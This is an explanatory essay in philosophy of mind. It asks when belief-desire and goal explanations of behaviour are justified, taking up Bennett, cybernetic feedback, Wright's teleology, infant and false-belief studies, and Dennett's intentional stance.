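# When belief and goal language is justified in explaining behaviour

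## Three ways to explain behaviour

Belief-desire explanation is the everyday practice of explaining what someone does by what they think and want. It works so well between people that few people see a need to defend it. Philosophers of mind and comparative psychologists disagree about whether it also applies to apes, spiders, plants or machines. They also disagree about what would settle the matter, because the same behaviour can nearly always also be explained without mentioning thoughts or wants.

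A geologist explains a river's westward bend by the slope of the valley, the hard rock on the eastern bank and the pull of gravity on the water. This is a causal explanation. It cites prior physical conditions and general laws or mechanisms, and does not need to mention goals or beliefs.

The behaviour of a thermostat that switches on a boiler can also be explained by its causes. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett describes a thermostat whose switch closes when its temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens when it rises to 70. But someone who asks why the boiler came on will usually be content to hear that it came on to keep the room at about 68, which is what the makers built the thermostat to do. This is a teleological explanation (from the Greek *telos*, an end), which explains behaviour by the result it serves or has as its goal. It does not imply that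 anything in the thermostat represents 68 degrees, although some philosophers have been willing to treat the device as having beliefs.

Finally, a woman is looking for her keys in the kitchen, but they are in her coat in the hall. If we knew only that her goal was to find the keys, we would expect her to be in the hall, where a search would succeed. She is in the kitchen because she thinks the keys are there. In a belief-desire explanation, a system does what it believes will get it what it wants. The explanation of her search therefore depends on her goal and on where she thinks the keys are, not on where they actually are.

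One event can have all of these explanations at once. The woman's walk to the kitchen has physical causes, but a full account of her nerves and muscles would not make the remark about her keys false. Most philosophers of action now hold that beliefs and desires are causes too. According to the chapter *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many of Donald Davidson's contemporaries were convinced in 1963 that a person's reasons could not cause anything, and his article of that year, "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", was mainly what ended the consensus. Sehon (2000) disagrees with Davidson, arguing in *An argument against the causal theory of action explanation* that beliefs could explain behaviour causally only if they were brain states, and that they are not. Sehon concludes that explanations of action are teleological, which would make the belief-desire kind a branch of the teleological kind. Bennett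 doubts that the question is definite enough to be worth addressing. Reserving "causal explanation" for the physical kind is a convenience and takes no side in the dispute.

### Belief, desire and intention

*Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) defines belief as the attitude we have when we regard something as true. This covers beliefs about arithmetic and religion as well as lost keys. Beliefs matter for explaining behaviour because they represent how things are and guide action together with what the believer wants. To represent something in this sense, an inner state must stand for it, steer behaviour accordingly and be capable of getting it wrong. A desire, or want, represents an outcome and disposes its owner to bring that outcome about.

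The content of a belief or desire is what it represents. In English, we usually state it in a clause beginning with "that", as in "She believes *that the keys are in the kitchen*." Different attitudes can have the same content. She might instead hope or fear that the keys are in the kitchen. Content also doesn't depend on a particular language. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* points out, we share Galileo's belief that the earth moves, though he presumably did not express it in English.

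Beliefs and desires differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. A belief is mistaken if it doesn't match the world. A desire that doesn't match the world is unfulfilled rather than mistaken, and the world has to change to fulfil it. The standard illustration, retold in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, comes from Elizabeth Anscombe. A shopper fills a basket from a list, while a detective follows him and lists what is in the basket. If list and basket don't match, the detective corrects his list, whereas the shopper has to change what is in the basket. Anscombe was writing about the thought that goes into acting, but the contrast also applies to beliefs, which are like the detective's list, and desires, which are like the shopper's.

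An intention is a settled commitment to a course of action. The woman may want both to go out and to stay in with her book, but once she has decided to leave at nine, she has an intention. Bratman (1987) developed the best-known account of this kind, in which intentions are elements of partial plans. He pointed out that they control conduct, have inertia (people do not reopen the question every minute), and feed into further reasoning, as when she works out which bus to catch. Davidson first treated talk of someone's intention as a way of redescribing an action in terms of a belief and a favourable attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) records that he later changed his mind. A person can intend to write a book review without having opened the book, and then there is no action yet to redescribe.

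Philosophers disagree about whether intention is something more than belief and desire. In *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, Sinhababu argues that an intention is a desire-belief pair. On his view, good evidence that an animal or machine has beliefs and desires provides most of what we need to show that it has intentions, whereas on Bratman's view, the same evidence leaves open whether it ever intends anything.

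In ordinary English, "intentional" means "done on purpose", but philosophers also use it to describe a mental state's power to be about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* connects the term with the Latin *tendere* and the image of the mind as a bow that can aim arrows at different targets. It credits the modern use to a book Franz Brentano published in 1874. A mental state can be about something that doesn't exist, as when someone admires Sherlock Holmes. The woman's belief about her keys is intentional in this sense even though she never set out to have it, and so are her fears and hopes. When philosophers write "intentional explanation", they generally mean belief-desire explanation, and "intentional" refers to the aboutness of the beliefs and desires cited.

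### Why belief and desire work only together

Jay has heard that Sally will be at the party tonight, but we can't predict from that alone whether he will go. If he wants to avoid her, he will stay at home (this is the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example), and if he wants to see her, the same belief will lead him to go. Wanting to avoid Sally also gives Jay no reason to stay away from any place until he has some idea of where she will be. In *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, a paper on the study of animal minds, Bennett (1990) makes the general point that facts about what an animal thinks or remembers bear on its behaviour only in combination with facts about what it wants.

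A belief and a desire together give only a rough prediction, because other desires compete. A thirsty man who knows there is a drink in the fridge may stay on the couch. This suggests that he wanted something else more, so it does not refute the explanation we would have given if he had got up.

Beliefs and goals produce behaviour together, so an observer can infer what an animal thinks from its behaviour only by assuming what it wants, and vice versa. If both are unknown, the observer can always invent a pair that fits. Bennett imagines an animal that climbs a tree. Perhaps it wanted to get warm and thought there was a fire up there, or wanted food and thought the treetop was edible, or wanted a mate and thought one was waiting in the branches. Because each of these pairs would make sense of the climb, none of them explains it. Pairs invented afresh for each episode are unconnected, so they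 can't be used to predict what the animal will do next. They also give the observer no way to detect that the animal is mistaken.

Bennett's remedy is to place outside constraints on both the belief and the desire. Beliefs must depend in some regular way on what the animal senses. Basic desires must stay the same or change slowly, unless a quick change has an observable cause, as when an animal that has just gorged itself no longer wants food. These constraints count against the story about the fire. If nothing the animal could see, smell or feel suggested a fire, it had no basis for the belief, and if it really wanted warmth, it should also have been moving into patches of sunlight. The constraints limit which explanations an observer can give, but Bennett concedes that two somewhat different accounts of an animal's mind may still fit all the evidence, perhaps with no fact to decide between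 them.

### What "justified" can mean

Suppose someone says that a dog is digging because it thinks there is a bone there. One might consider this statement justified if the dog really has that belief. One might instead care only whether the statement helps predict what the dog will do next, or require that it explain something about the digging that a description of nerves and paws leaves out.

A description can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. Navigators make good predictions by treating the stars as points on a rotating sphere, although no such sphere exists. People can predict a storm from a falling barometer, but the barometer doesn't explain the storm. Many true statements, such as that the dog is digging on a Tuesday, neither predict nor explain anything of interest. So two people can agree on every observation of the dog and still disagree about whether belief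 language is justified, because one wants to know what is going on inside the animal and the other wants a record of successful predictions.

Bennett holds that belief and desire belong in the account of an animal only if they help to explain its behaviour. He rejects two less demanding standards. If it were enough that an observer feels comfortable using mental words, the study of animal minds would be an exchange of reactions, with no evidence for its conclusions. If the words were only shorthand for patterns of behaviour, as "rodent" is shorthand for certain bodily features, they could not explain the behaviour they abbreviate, and nobody has worked out the equivalences between mental and behavioural words. Bennett uses prediction as his test of explanation. A statement explains behaviour if and only if it would have licensed a prediction of that behaviour. The barometer example casts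 doubt on whether licensing a prediction is enough for explanation, but the requirement that an explanation license one rules out the invented stories about the tree.

### Three defences against physics

Someone could still object that if chemistry and physiology can explain every movement an animal makes, using concepts that are deeper and apply more widely than "thinks" and "wants", we should always prefer physical explanations. Bennett sees three possible replies.

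The boldest justification is that some movements have no sufficient physical cause, so thought must supply what is missing. Descartes reasoned this way. He would attribute thoughts to others only if their bodily states alone could not have caused their behaviour, and he denied that other animals think because he believed bodily states could account for everything they do. His contemporary Antoine Arnauld warned him that people would find this hard to accept, since it seems incredible that light travelling from a wolf's body to a sheep's eye could make the sheep flee without the help of a soul. A gap in physical causes would justify belief-desire explanation most completely, because there would be no rival physical account. But there is no good reason to believe in such a gap. Arnauld's sense of what is incredible counted for little when people knew so little about how animals are built, and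 we now have some idea of how complex the brain is and of its chemical and electrical processes. Bennett adds that, even if physiology were less advanced, it would be foolish to let the claim that people think depend on no physical account of their behaviour ever succeeding.

The other extreme is to justify talk of beliefs and wants by our ignorance of the physical details, which often leaves us with no better explanation. This is a fair description of how people deal with dogs and with each other, but it is a weak justification, because it implies that we should stop explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires once we know the physiology. The same reasoning would also have justified calling storms angry when people did not know what caused them, though their ignorance was no evidence of anger.

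Bennett's own reply is that belief-desire explanation picks out patterns that physical explanation does not group together. He asks us to imagine an animal facing a predator and two people trying to predict what it will do. One knows roughly what the animal thinks and wants. She can predict that it will do something to improve its chances of escape, but not whether it will climb, swim or lie still. The other is a physiologist with nearly perfect knowledge of the animal's brain. He can predict that it will head for a certain tree and make climbing movements. He cannot predict that it will escape, because his figures are approximate and it may stop just short of the trunk or grip too loosely. Climbing, swimming and lying still may have no physical feature in common that is not also found in behaviour unrelated to predators. They belong together as things the animal does because it thinks they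 will save it. Anyone interested in that grouping has a reason to explain the behaviour by beliefs and desires, however much physiology she knows.

This is the most promising of the three replies, and it would still hold if we had a complete physiological account of the animal. But it does not yet show that we need beliefs to explain the pattern. "Does whatever improves its chances of escape" describes the behaviour by its result, and a teleological explanation could do the same without assuming that the animal has any view of its situation. The case for belief is stronger when the animal flees from a harmless shadow that looks like a predator, because fleeing then does not improve its chances.

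## Explaining behaviour by its goal alone

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American psychologist William James compared iron filings near a magnet with Romeo pursuing Juliet. The filings fly straight to the magnet and stick to it. If a card covers the magnet's poles, they press against the card and stay there, although a short trip round its edge would bring them to the magnet. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if a wall separates them, he climbs it or finds a way round. His goal is fixed and his path can vary, whereas the filings' path is fixed, whether or not it leads to the magnet. James drew the same contrast between air bubbles and a frog under an upturned jar of water. The bubbles rise to the top of the jar and stay there. The frog bumps against the glass, explores, then swims back down and escapes under the rim.

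James treated choosing means to a future end as the mark of mind because he thought that when an agent does this, an idea of the end helps determine its behaviour. But some of his own examples cast doubt on this. If an experimenter puts acid on a headless frog's right knee, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If the experimenter then cuts off that foot, the frog often uses the left one. The physiologist Goltz also found that frogs without cerebral hemispheres often got out from under the jar. Some of James's contemporaries concluded that even these frogs acted for a purpose, and James reported their reasoning without ruling on it. If a spinal cord can switch from one foot to the other, an animal can vary its means to a fixed end without any view of its situation. So we need to find out what Romeo and the frog share that the filings lack, without assuming from the start that it is an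 idea of the end.

### The river, step by step

A river looks more like Romeo than the filings do, because it flows around hills and boulders, overflows hollows and usually reaches the sea.

When rain falls on a hillside, gravity and the pressure of the surrounding water push each bit of water roughly down the slope at that spot. If the water runs into a closed basin, it collects because the ground slopes inwards on every side. As long as more water comes in than evaporates or soaks away, the surface rises until it is level with the lowest point on the rim. Water then spills down the slope on the far side, and the same process repeats lower down.

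None of these steps involves the sea. The water leaves at the lowest point of the rim, whether the far side leads to an ocean or to a desert hollow with no outlet. It will not flow up over a ridge one metre high to reach a much shorter route to the coast. If evaporation balances the inflow before the surface reaches the rim, the river ends there, as the Jordan does in the Dead Sea. James's bubbles are a similar case, except that air rises where water runs downhill. If he had gone on blowing, air would have filled the jar and escaped under its rim, although no single bubble would have behaved differently.

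We could still say that the river wants to reach the sea and thinks that this is the way, but we could say something similar about anything. Sayre-McCord (1989), in *Functional Explanations and Reasons as Causes*, imagines someone who explains the behaviour of rocks by saying that they want to make people happy and believe that the best way to do so is to stay passive and let gravity push them around. John Searle has used flowing water to make a similar complaint about generous standards for having a mind. The river's supposed goal also predicts its course less well than the slope of the land does. Someone who knew only that rivers aim for the sea would wrongly expect the Jordan to get there, when it ends in the Dead Sea, a landlocked lake.

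### Steering by error

A homing torpedo, by contrast, does respond to where its target is. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) bases its account of purpose on this feature and applies it to both animals and machines. The paper grew out of war work. *The Birth of Cybernetics* recounts that Wiener and Bigelow had tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The device was unsuccessful, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between a present state and an intended one.

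Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to some other object or event. A clock does not qualify because its hands move towards no final condition, even though its maker had a purpose and its movement is orderly. A gun doesn't qualify either, since people can also fire it at random. A target-seeking torpedo qualifies because a signal from the target controls its course through negative feedback. The signal varies with how far off course the torpedo is, the rudder turns to reduce that error, and the correction shrinks as the error does. The signal can be an echo or a sound that the target gives off, and McCulloch noted that the same description fits both. Positive feedback, as in some amplifiers, adds to the input instead of correcting an error, so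 Rosenblueth and colleagues use "teleological" only for behaviour controlled by negative feedback.

Feedback does not guarantee success. A machine that chases a moving light may overshoot, receive a stronger signal to turn back, overshoot further the other way, and eventually miss. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this with patients with disease of the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. Feedback does not require foresight either. A cat runs towards where the mouse will be, while an amoeba only follows the source it reacts to. The researchers count both as purposeful.

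The torpedo passes this test easily, but a young sunflower passes it only by day. It turns from east to west with the sun because one side of its stem grows faster than the other, but overnight it swings back to face east, before the sun has risen and can give it a signal. Rosenblueth and colleagues are not quite consistent about such cases. They suggest that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, but they also class some behaviour without it as purposeful, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which is too fast for the snake to correct by sight.

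A marble in a round bowl is a harder case. The higher up the side we place it, the steeper the slope beneath it and the faster it accelerates back, which looks like a correction in proportion to an error. Rosenblueth and colleagues can exclude both the marble and the river, because on their scheme only active behaviour can be purposeful, and behaviour is active only if the object itself supplies the energy. But this also excludes too much. They class a bird's soaring as passive because the energy the bird controls remains outside it, so a vulture soaring towards a carcass would have no purpose. A better reason to exclude the marble is that nothing in it registers how far it is from the bottom. It responds at each point to the slope beneath it, and it would roll in the same way if that slope led to a hole in the side of the bowl.

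### One result by many routes

Negative feedback is one of several mechanisms that might produce the pattern of behaviour in James's contrast. Richard Braithwaite, Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel are the mid-century writers best known for trying to define the pattern itself. Such definitions rely on two features, persistence and plasticity. Behaviour is persistent if it keeps to a result, or returns to it, despite disturbances. It is plastic if the system can reach the result from different starting points or by different routes. *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* (Butterfill 2001), in the course of a different argument, gives a standard definition that is much the same but applies to agents. The agent has a goal, which might lead to any of a range of actions and normally leads to the one most appropriate for achieving it. This definition is useful for recognising purposive behaviour, but it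 can't explain what having a goal is, because it assumes an agent who already has one.

The marble again looks like a counterexample, because we can push it up any side of the bowl and it will return to the bottom by a different path each time. To exclude such cases, Nagel required that the disturbance and the correction be independent of each other. A ship can change course while the torpedo's rudder stays where it is, for instance because a wire has come loose, so it takes a working mechanism to make the rudder respond to the ship. The marble fails the requirement because pushing it up the side already determines the force that will bring it back. The sunflower meets it, since the sun crosses the sky whether or not the stem bends.

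Plasticity also comes in degrees. The torpedo corrects for currents and for the ship's turns, but it will run into a sandbank between it and the ship, just as the filings ran into the card, whereas Romeo would go round. Saying which disturbances a system can cope with is therefore more informative than saying whether it is goal-directed.

*Explaining Actions* (Grigore, 2022) examines whether the philosopher Arthur Collins succeeded in extending the idea to all human action. Collins began with systems that clearly compensate for disturbances, such as a body that keeps its temperature steady, and moved on to a helmsman who keeps a boat on course through wind and swell. Switching on a light is harder to explain this way, because it doesn't restore a lit state that something had disturbed. Collins answered that the action compensates for the fact that the light would not have come on by itself,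 and that the person would have tried something else if the switch had failed.

Grigore objects that a constant result in changing conditions may not be compensation at all. A broken gauge shows the same figure whatever it measures, and an object can stay at one temperature because the air outside has no effect on it. She proposes that the result must be a *response* to the disturbance. In a living body, we can trace the response through its causes: cold air starts to cool the body, and the cooling sets off the reaction that warms it again. Collins was unsure whether the wind causes the helmsman's action in this way, so he relied on the claim that the helmsman would not have moved as he did if the wind had not shifted. Grigore answers that this establishes some connection but not which kind. In the river example, the water would not have turned east if a rockfall had not blocked the valley,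 but it is not compensating for anything.

### Behaviour that occurs because of where it leads

The helmsman moves the wheel because doing so will bring the boat back on course. The water doesn't turn east because of where that will take it. Larry Wright, in *Teleological Explanations* (1976), made this difference the core of his account. Koons (1998) attributes the same account to Charles Taylor's earlier work and states it in two clauses. Behaviour B occurs for the sake of goal G just in case:

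(i) B tends to bring about G, and

(ii) B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

The river satisfies the first clause, since flowing down the valley tends to bring the water to the sea. It fails the second, because the upper river would flow exactly as before if an earthquake diverted the lower valley into a desert. The marble fails in the same way, so ruling it out doesn't require a special condition about independence.

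The torpedo satisfies both clauses. Turning to port when the noise comes from port tends to bring about a hit, and the torpedo turns that way because such turns tend to bring about hits. If they had led it away from ships, the engineers would have wired the rudder the other way round. For the sunflower, natural selection takes the place of the engineers. If turning with the sun helped earlier sunflowers to leave more offspring, then sunflowers turn today partly because of what turning does. The same explanation covers the movement back to the east at night, which was awkward for the feedback account. Neither explanation requires anything in the plant or the torpedo to represent the goal. James had already observed that plants grow and move in ways that are useful to them, though most of us suppose that automatic mechanisms produce this behaviour.

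Wright's formula also helps with an old suspicion about goals. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* quotes Nagel's explanation that many scientists distrust teleology because they equate it with the belief that future events are "active agents in their own realization". On Wright's formula, a rudder's turn at 11:55 depends on a general fact that was already true, that turns of this kind lead to hits. The hit at noon does not cause the turn. Nissen, in *Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior*, denies that this removes the threat of backward causation where the behaviour is not human. For torpedoes and sunflowers, I think their history removes it, since earlier turns and their effects came before the present one.

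One drawback of that answer is that it denies purpose to a perfect copy of the torpedo assembled by a freak accident in a scrapyard. The copy would steer in exactly the same way, but on Wright's formula its turns would have no goal, because no engineer wired it that way for what the wiring does. On the feedback account, it would be as purposeful as the original. Someone who wants to predict what the copy will do next has reason to prefer the feedback account, while Wright's formula is more useful for explaining why such things exist at all.

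### Goals that are never reached

Both accounts can explain why a torpedo turned towards a ship even if it missed, as many do, although a hit that never happened seems unable to explain anything. One account appeals to the error signal, which existed even if the torpedo then ran out of fuel. The other appeals to the tendency of such turns to bring about hits, which doesn't require a hit every time, just as sugar tends to dissolve in water even if it stays in the bowl.

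Explaining behaviour by its goal alone is harder when the goal involves something that doesn't exist, as when a cat waits beside a mousehole with no mouse in it. Rosenblueth and colleagues define a goal as a relation to another object, and feedback requires signals from the goal, but here there is no mouse to send any. One reply is to redescribe the goal. Perhaps the cat is only staying close to a smell, just as a torpedo that chases a noisy decoy is steering towards a source of noise. But then the torpedo has reached its goal and made no mistake, so engineers who want to know what went wrong will have to mention the ship it was meant to hit. Wright's formula allows a better reply, which is that cats wait at mouseholes because doing so tends to lead to mice, even though this hole is empty.

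This reply fails if nothing could ever achieve the goal. Suppose a man spends years trying to square the circle with ruler and compass. Such attempts never succeed, so his failure can't be treated as an exception to what usually happens. The natural explanation of his efforts is his belief that it can be done. Nissen uses impossible goals as an objection to Wright, and he also denies that people's intentional actions occur because of the consequences they actually tend to have.

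### Infants and the jumping circle

People can nevertheless explain much behaviour without mentioning beliefs. Csibra and Gergely, in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, argue that infants do so in their first year. In the experiment they describe, nine- and twelve-month-olds watched an animation in which a small circle repeatedly approached a large one by jumping over a rectangle between them. Infants look less at a scene as they get used to it and tend to look longer at something unexpected. Once the infants were used to the jumping, the experimenters removed the rectangle. In some test scenes the small circle made its familiar jump, now over nothing, and in others it went straight to the large circle, which the infants had never seen it do. The infants looked longer at the familiar jump.

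An infant who had only learned how the circle moves should have found the straight path more surprising. Csibra and Gergely conclude that the infants expected the circle to take the most sensible available route to its goal. Under what they call the principle of rational action, a goal explains an action only if the action looks like the most justifiable way to reach it, given the physical obstacles. The explanation consists of the action, the goal and the situation. Adults who watch such animations tend to add that the small circle *wants* to reach the other one and *thinks* it can't pass through the rectangle. The infants need not attribute this desire or belief to the circle, because they can work out what it should do from where the rectangle is.

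The circle in the experiment had no goal, so the infants' expectations can't show when a goal explanation is true. They do suggest that an observer can use one to predict behaviour without having any notion of belief, although Csibra and Gergely acknowledge that they could not rule out that the infants were attributing desires. They proposed testing children with autism, who have particular difficulty with tasks about what other people think. If these children could predict the circle's path, attributing goals would not depend on understanding other people's minds. Nobody had run that test at the time of the paper.

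### When the agent is wrong about the situation

The infants' method works as long as the agent and the observer are dealing with the same facts. In a classic test that Wimmer and Perner introduced in 1983, Sally puts a toy in one box and leaves the room, and Tom moves it to another box while she is out. Children are asked where she will look when she comes back. Peters reviews the results in *Teleology and Mentalizing in the Explanation of Action*. Three-year-olds consistently say that she will look in the second box, where the toy is. Typically developing children start to give the right answer, the first box, at about four.

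Three-year-olds wrongly say that Sally will look in the second box, but their answer isn't random, because that is where she *should* look if she wants the toy. Her goal and the toy's actual position are reasons to look there, and nothing about the boxes as they now are is a reason to look in the first box. To explain why she goes to the first box, we have to cite how she takes things to be. We have to do the same for the woman looking for her keys in the kitchen, but not for the river, the torpedo or the sunflower. Csibra and Gergely describe the child's move to this kind of explanation as an extension of the same reasoning. The child still assumes that people do what is sensible, but now judges what is sensible by a situation that exists only in the other person's mind. The child then treats the goal as a desire and the supposed situation as a belief.

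The age at which children make this change is less certain. Csibra and Gergely based their view partly on knowing of no sign that infants understood beliefs at the age when they already understood goals. Peters notes that later tests, which need no spoken answer and may instead measure how long a child looks at a scene, found some sensitivity to false beliefs at seven months. If that is right, the two abilities may not develop one after the other. The logical difference between the two kinds of explanation does not depend on when children grasp it.

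Josef Perner and Johannes Roessler, whose view Peters criticises, think that goal explanation still works in the case of the moved toy. They hold that an older child can reason that if the toy were still in the first box, Sally would have a good reason to go there, and can explain her search by this reason "from her perspective" without attributing a mental state to her. This may correctly describe the child's reasoning, but Sally herself still needs a belief, because something has to make her act on the toy's old position rather than its new one, and the toy itself can't do that. Peters adds that even ordinary goal explanations seem to presuppose belief. It sounds natural to say that a woman is running because that is the way to catch her train, but very odd to add that she doesn't believe it is.

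A single mistake is still weak evidence of belief. A torpedo that hits a decoy also makes a mistake, but we can explain its course by the decoy's noise and the torpedo's wiring. Similarly, we could predict Sally's search from the rule "She goes back to wherever she last put the toy", without mentioning what she thinks. Whether her inner trace of the toy's old location amounts to a belief is a separate question, which depends on whether that trace can itself be wrong.

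### Acting with and without reasons in view

Ashwin buys lilies for Sarah to cheer her up. His reason may be that she likes lilies, or that she likes getting flowers of any kind. Butterfill asks what makes one of these his reason rather than the other. On the view he calls Mentalist, her liking lilies is Ashwin's reason because he acts on a mental state with that content. On the view he calls Teleologist, it is his reason if it is a condition for buying them to succeed in the normal way, for instance because earlier gifts of this sort succeeded when the recipients liked them. The two views can agree about Ashwin's reason in every case and still disagree about what makes it his reason.

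Philosophers usually treat these as rival theories of one thing. Butterfill argues that each is right about a different kind of purposive action. We sometimes run for a bus without knowing whether we hope to reach it in time or hope the driver will see us and wait. The running has a purpose, and there may be reasons why we do it, but we are not aware of them as reasons. Butterfill puts rats' behaviour in the same class, citing experiments in which rats that have been made averse to a reward keep working for it until they encounter it again. He doubts that rats think about their reasons, so if their behaviour is purposive, the Mentalist view can't cover every purposive action.

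His counterexample to the Teleologist is Tom, a driver who overtakes recklessly to impress his passenger, Ayesha, although he knows that bad driving won't impress her. Tom is irrational because he acts against considerations he accepts. He has a purpose, so he isn't in a blind frenzy, and he isn't simply misinformed. On the Teleologist's view, Tom's reasons are the conditions under which the action would normally succeed, so they can only favour overtaking, and the fact that Ayesha won't be impressed plays no part in the explanation. A Teleologist might reply that showing off has often impressed people, and that Tom's knowing it won't work this time is a separate fact about him. But this would make the overtaking a misfire, like a torpedo's run at a decoy, and would leave out what is foolish about it.

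Butterfill's distinction differs from the one between goals and beliefs. Both of his theorists accept that beliefs help to cause actions, and he allows that rats may have beliefs, but he doubts that they can consider their reasons as reasons. An animal might therefore search in the wrong place because of a false belief without being able to ask itself why it is searching there. Someone who attributes beliefs only to animals that can reflect on their reasons is asking for more than the case of the moved toy requires.

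## Prediction as the test: Dennett's intentional stance

Someone playing chess against a computer needs to predict its next move, and may not care what goes on inside it. In 1971 the American philosopher Daniel Dennett asked how such a player could make that prediction. His answer grew into a general account of belief, in which the test of whether something has beliefs is whether attributing them to it successfully predicts its behaviour.

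### Three stances towards a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, distinguishes three ways to predict the computer's next move. From the physical stance, we use the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. In principle we could trace the energy of each keystroke through the circuits to the machine's typed reply, but there are far too many variables to do this. In practice people reserve the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that nothing will happen because the computer isn't plugged in.

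From the design stance, we ignore the physical details and assume that the machine will work as designed. An opponent who had the program could follow its instructions by hand and arrive at the move. We also take this stance towards an alarm clock when we expect it to ring at the time it is set for, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

By 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict in this way. An opponent's best hope of predicting a program's move was to work out the most rational one, given the rules, the machine's goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence) and its information about the position. This method, the intentional stance, assumes that the machine is working and also that its design is good, so it can fail where the design stance would succeed. A program with a flawed design may run exactly as written and still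 make a foolish move, which an opponent looking for the best move would not predict.

One person can use the intentional stance to play against the computer, the design stance to improve it and the physical stance to repair it. Dennett called the choice between them pragmatic. He also set aside the question of whether the computer really has beliefs, because his definition of an "intentional system" required only that we can explain and predict the system's behaviour by ascribing beliefs to it. Someone who prefers to speak of the computer's "information" will make the same predictions, but Dennett warned that using this word does not avoid the issue. A sheikh who owns an English encyclopaedia but can't read English has the information in a sense, but he can't use it to guide anything he does. The computer must possess its information in a stronger sense to use it in choosing a move.

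### Working out what a system should believe

Ten years later, Dennett (1981) set out the method step by step in *True Believers*. We first decide to treat the system as a rational agent. We then work out what beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Finally, we predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. "Ought" here refers to what a rational agent in that position would believe and want, and has no moral sense.

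The rule for beliefs is to attribute all the truths that bear on the system's interests and that its experience has made available. People in a crowded room could easily compare the number of spectacles with the number of trousers, but they form no belief about the ratio unless it interests them. If we follow the rule, we attribute slightly too many beliefs, since people forget things. We also attribute no false beliefs, so each of these needs its own explanation, which will consist mainly of true beliefs. A drinker may wrongly think there is a snake on the barstool because he rightly believes that he is sitting in a bar and that he seems to see a snake a yard away. If the woman looking for her keys in the kitchen put them in her coat herself, the rule implies that she knows where they are. We might explain her mistake by adding that she usually leaves them on the kitchen table and was on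 the phone when she came in.

We first attribute a short list of basic desires to the system (survival, food, comfort, procreation, entertainment and the absence of pain), then add desires for whatever it believes is the best way to satisfy them. Speech lets us attribute far more specific desires, such as a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of chilled white Burgundy, but it can also make desires look more exact than they are. For example, someone who asks for baked beans has no particular number of beans in mind.

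The intentional stance usually gives coarse predictions. In a typical chess position, it narrows many legal moves down to perhaps half a dozen. We may be able to predict that a politician will side with the unions against his party, but not the exact words of his speech. But we can link these predictions into long chains. If the US secretary of state announced that he was a paid Soviet agent, we could expect the president to consult the cabinet and suspend him, reporters to write about it, and readers to send letters about the editorials. No practical extension of physics or biology would allow anyone to predict that sequence.

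In 1981 Dennett also argued, more boldly than in 1971, that any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously" predictable in this way is a believer in the fullest sense. On this view, believing that the keys are in the kitchen just means being a system whose behaviour is best predicted by an interpretation that includes that belief. Good predictions don't generally guarantee truth, since navigators can predict well by imagining a sphere of stars that doesn't exist. Belief is supposed to be different because being predictable in this way is all there is to being a believer. Whether the intentional stance would succeed is a matter of fact, even though we choose whether to take it.

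### Lecterns, lightning and clams

The intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict people, animals and chess computers, but it doesn't improve our predictions of a lectern. Dennett uses this difference to answer the objection that his thesis makes everything a believer. We could explain why a lectern stays put by supposing that it is rational, thinks it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Dennett replies that we already knew the lectern would not move, and chose a belief and a desire to fit. We could equally have said that it wants to travel and believes it is on a ship.

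Lightning is harder to dismiss. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path, so you can protect an underground water pump by giving the lightning a better, more obvious one. This advice is useful to someone who knows nothing about electricity. Dennett grants that the strategy works here, at least slightly, and he thinks the task of sorting systems that really have beliefs from those we merely treat as if they did is endless. But the word "voluminously" gives us a reason to rank lightning very low. We can attribute only one want to it, which never changes, and one kind of opinion. Being "tricked" once doesn't make it harder to trick again. The want and the opinion let us predict which path a strike will probably take and almost nothing else.

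Belief language is a little more useful for predicting clams than lightning. If a clam believes there is danger, we can expect it to keep its shell shut until it is convinced that the danger has passed. But we could predict nearly as much from the rule that a disturbed clam stays shut for a while. Similarly, Dennett recommends planting apple trees that are "cautious about concluding that it is spring" where storms come late, but a gardener could use a rule about temperature instead. The predictive test therefore gives us a scale, with people near one end and lightning near the other, and no point at which belief begins. Dennett accepts this, although it means we cannot use the test to settle whether a clam has beliefs.

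### Physicists from Mars

The reply about the lectern faces an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. If we can rule out the lectern as a believer because we can predict it without the intentional stance, then a better physicist can rule out more. Nozick imagined Martians who find people as simple as engineers find thermostats, and who predict the movements of everyone on Wall Street from the particles alone. The Martians don't need to attribute beliefs to us to predict what we do, so it seems that we are believers for each other but not for them, and that whether someone has beliefs would depend on how clever the observer is.

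Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors, and predict the exact movements of his fingers and vocal cords. The market would have behaved the same way if he had used different words, or if someone else had placed the order. Martians who don't realise this have failed to understand the event, however accurately they predicted it. Similarly, someone who knew the position of every atom in a spark plug would still not understand engines unless she also knew that a different device could do the same job in the same socket.

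Dennett adds a contest between a Martian and a person. Both watch Mrs Gardner answer the phone and hear her ask her husband to bring wine when he comes home with his boss. The person predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating such things as the braking that will prevent a collision five miles away. To the Martian, the person's success looks like magic.

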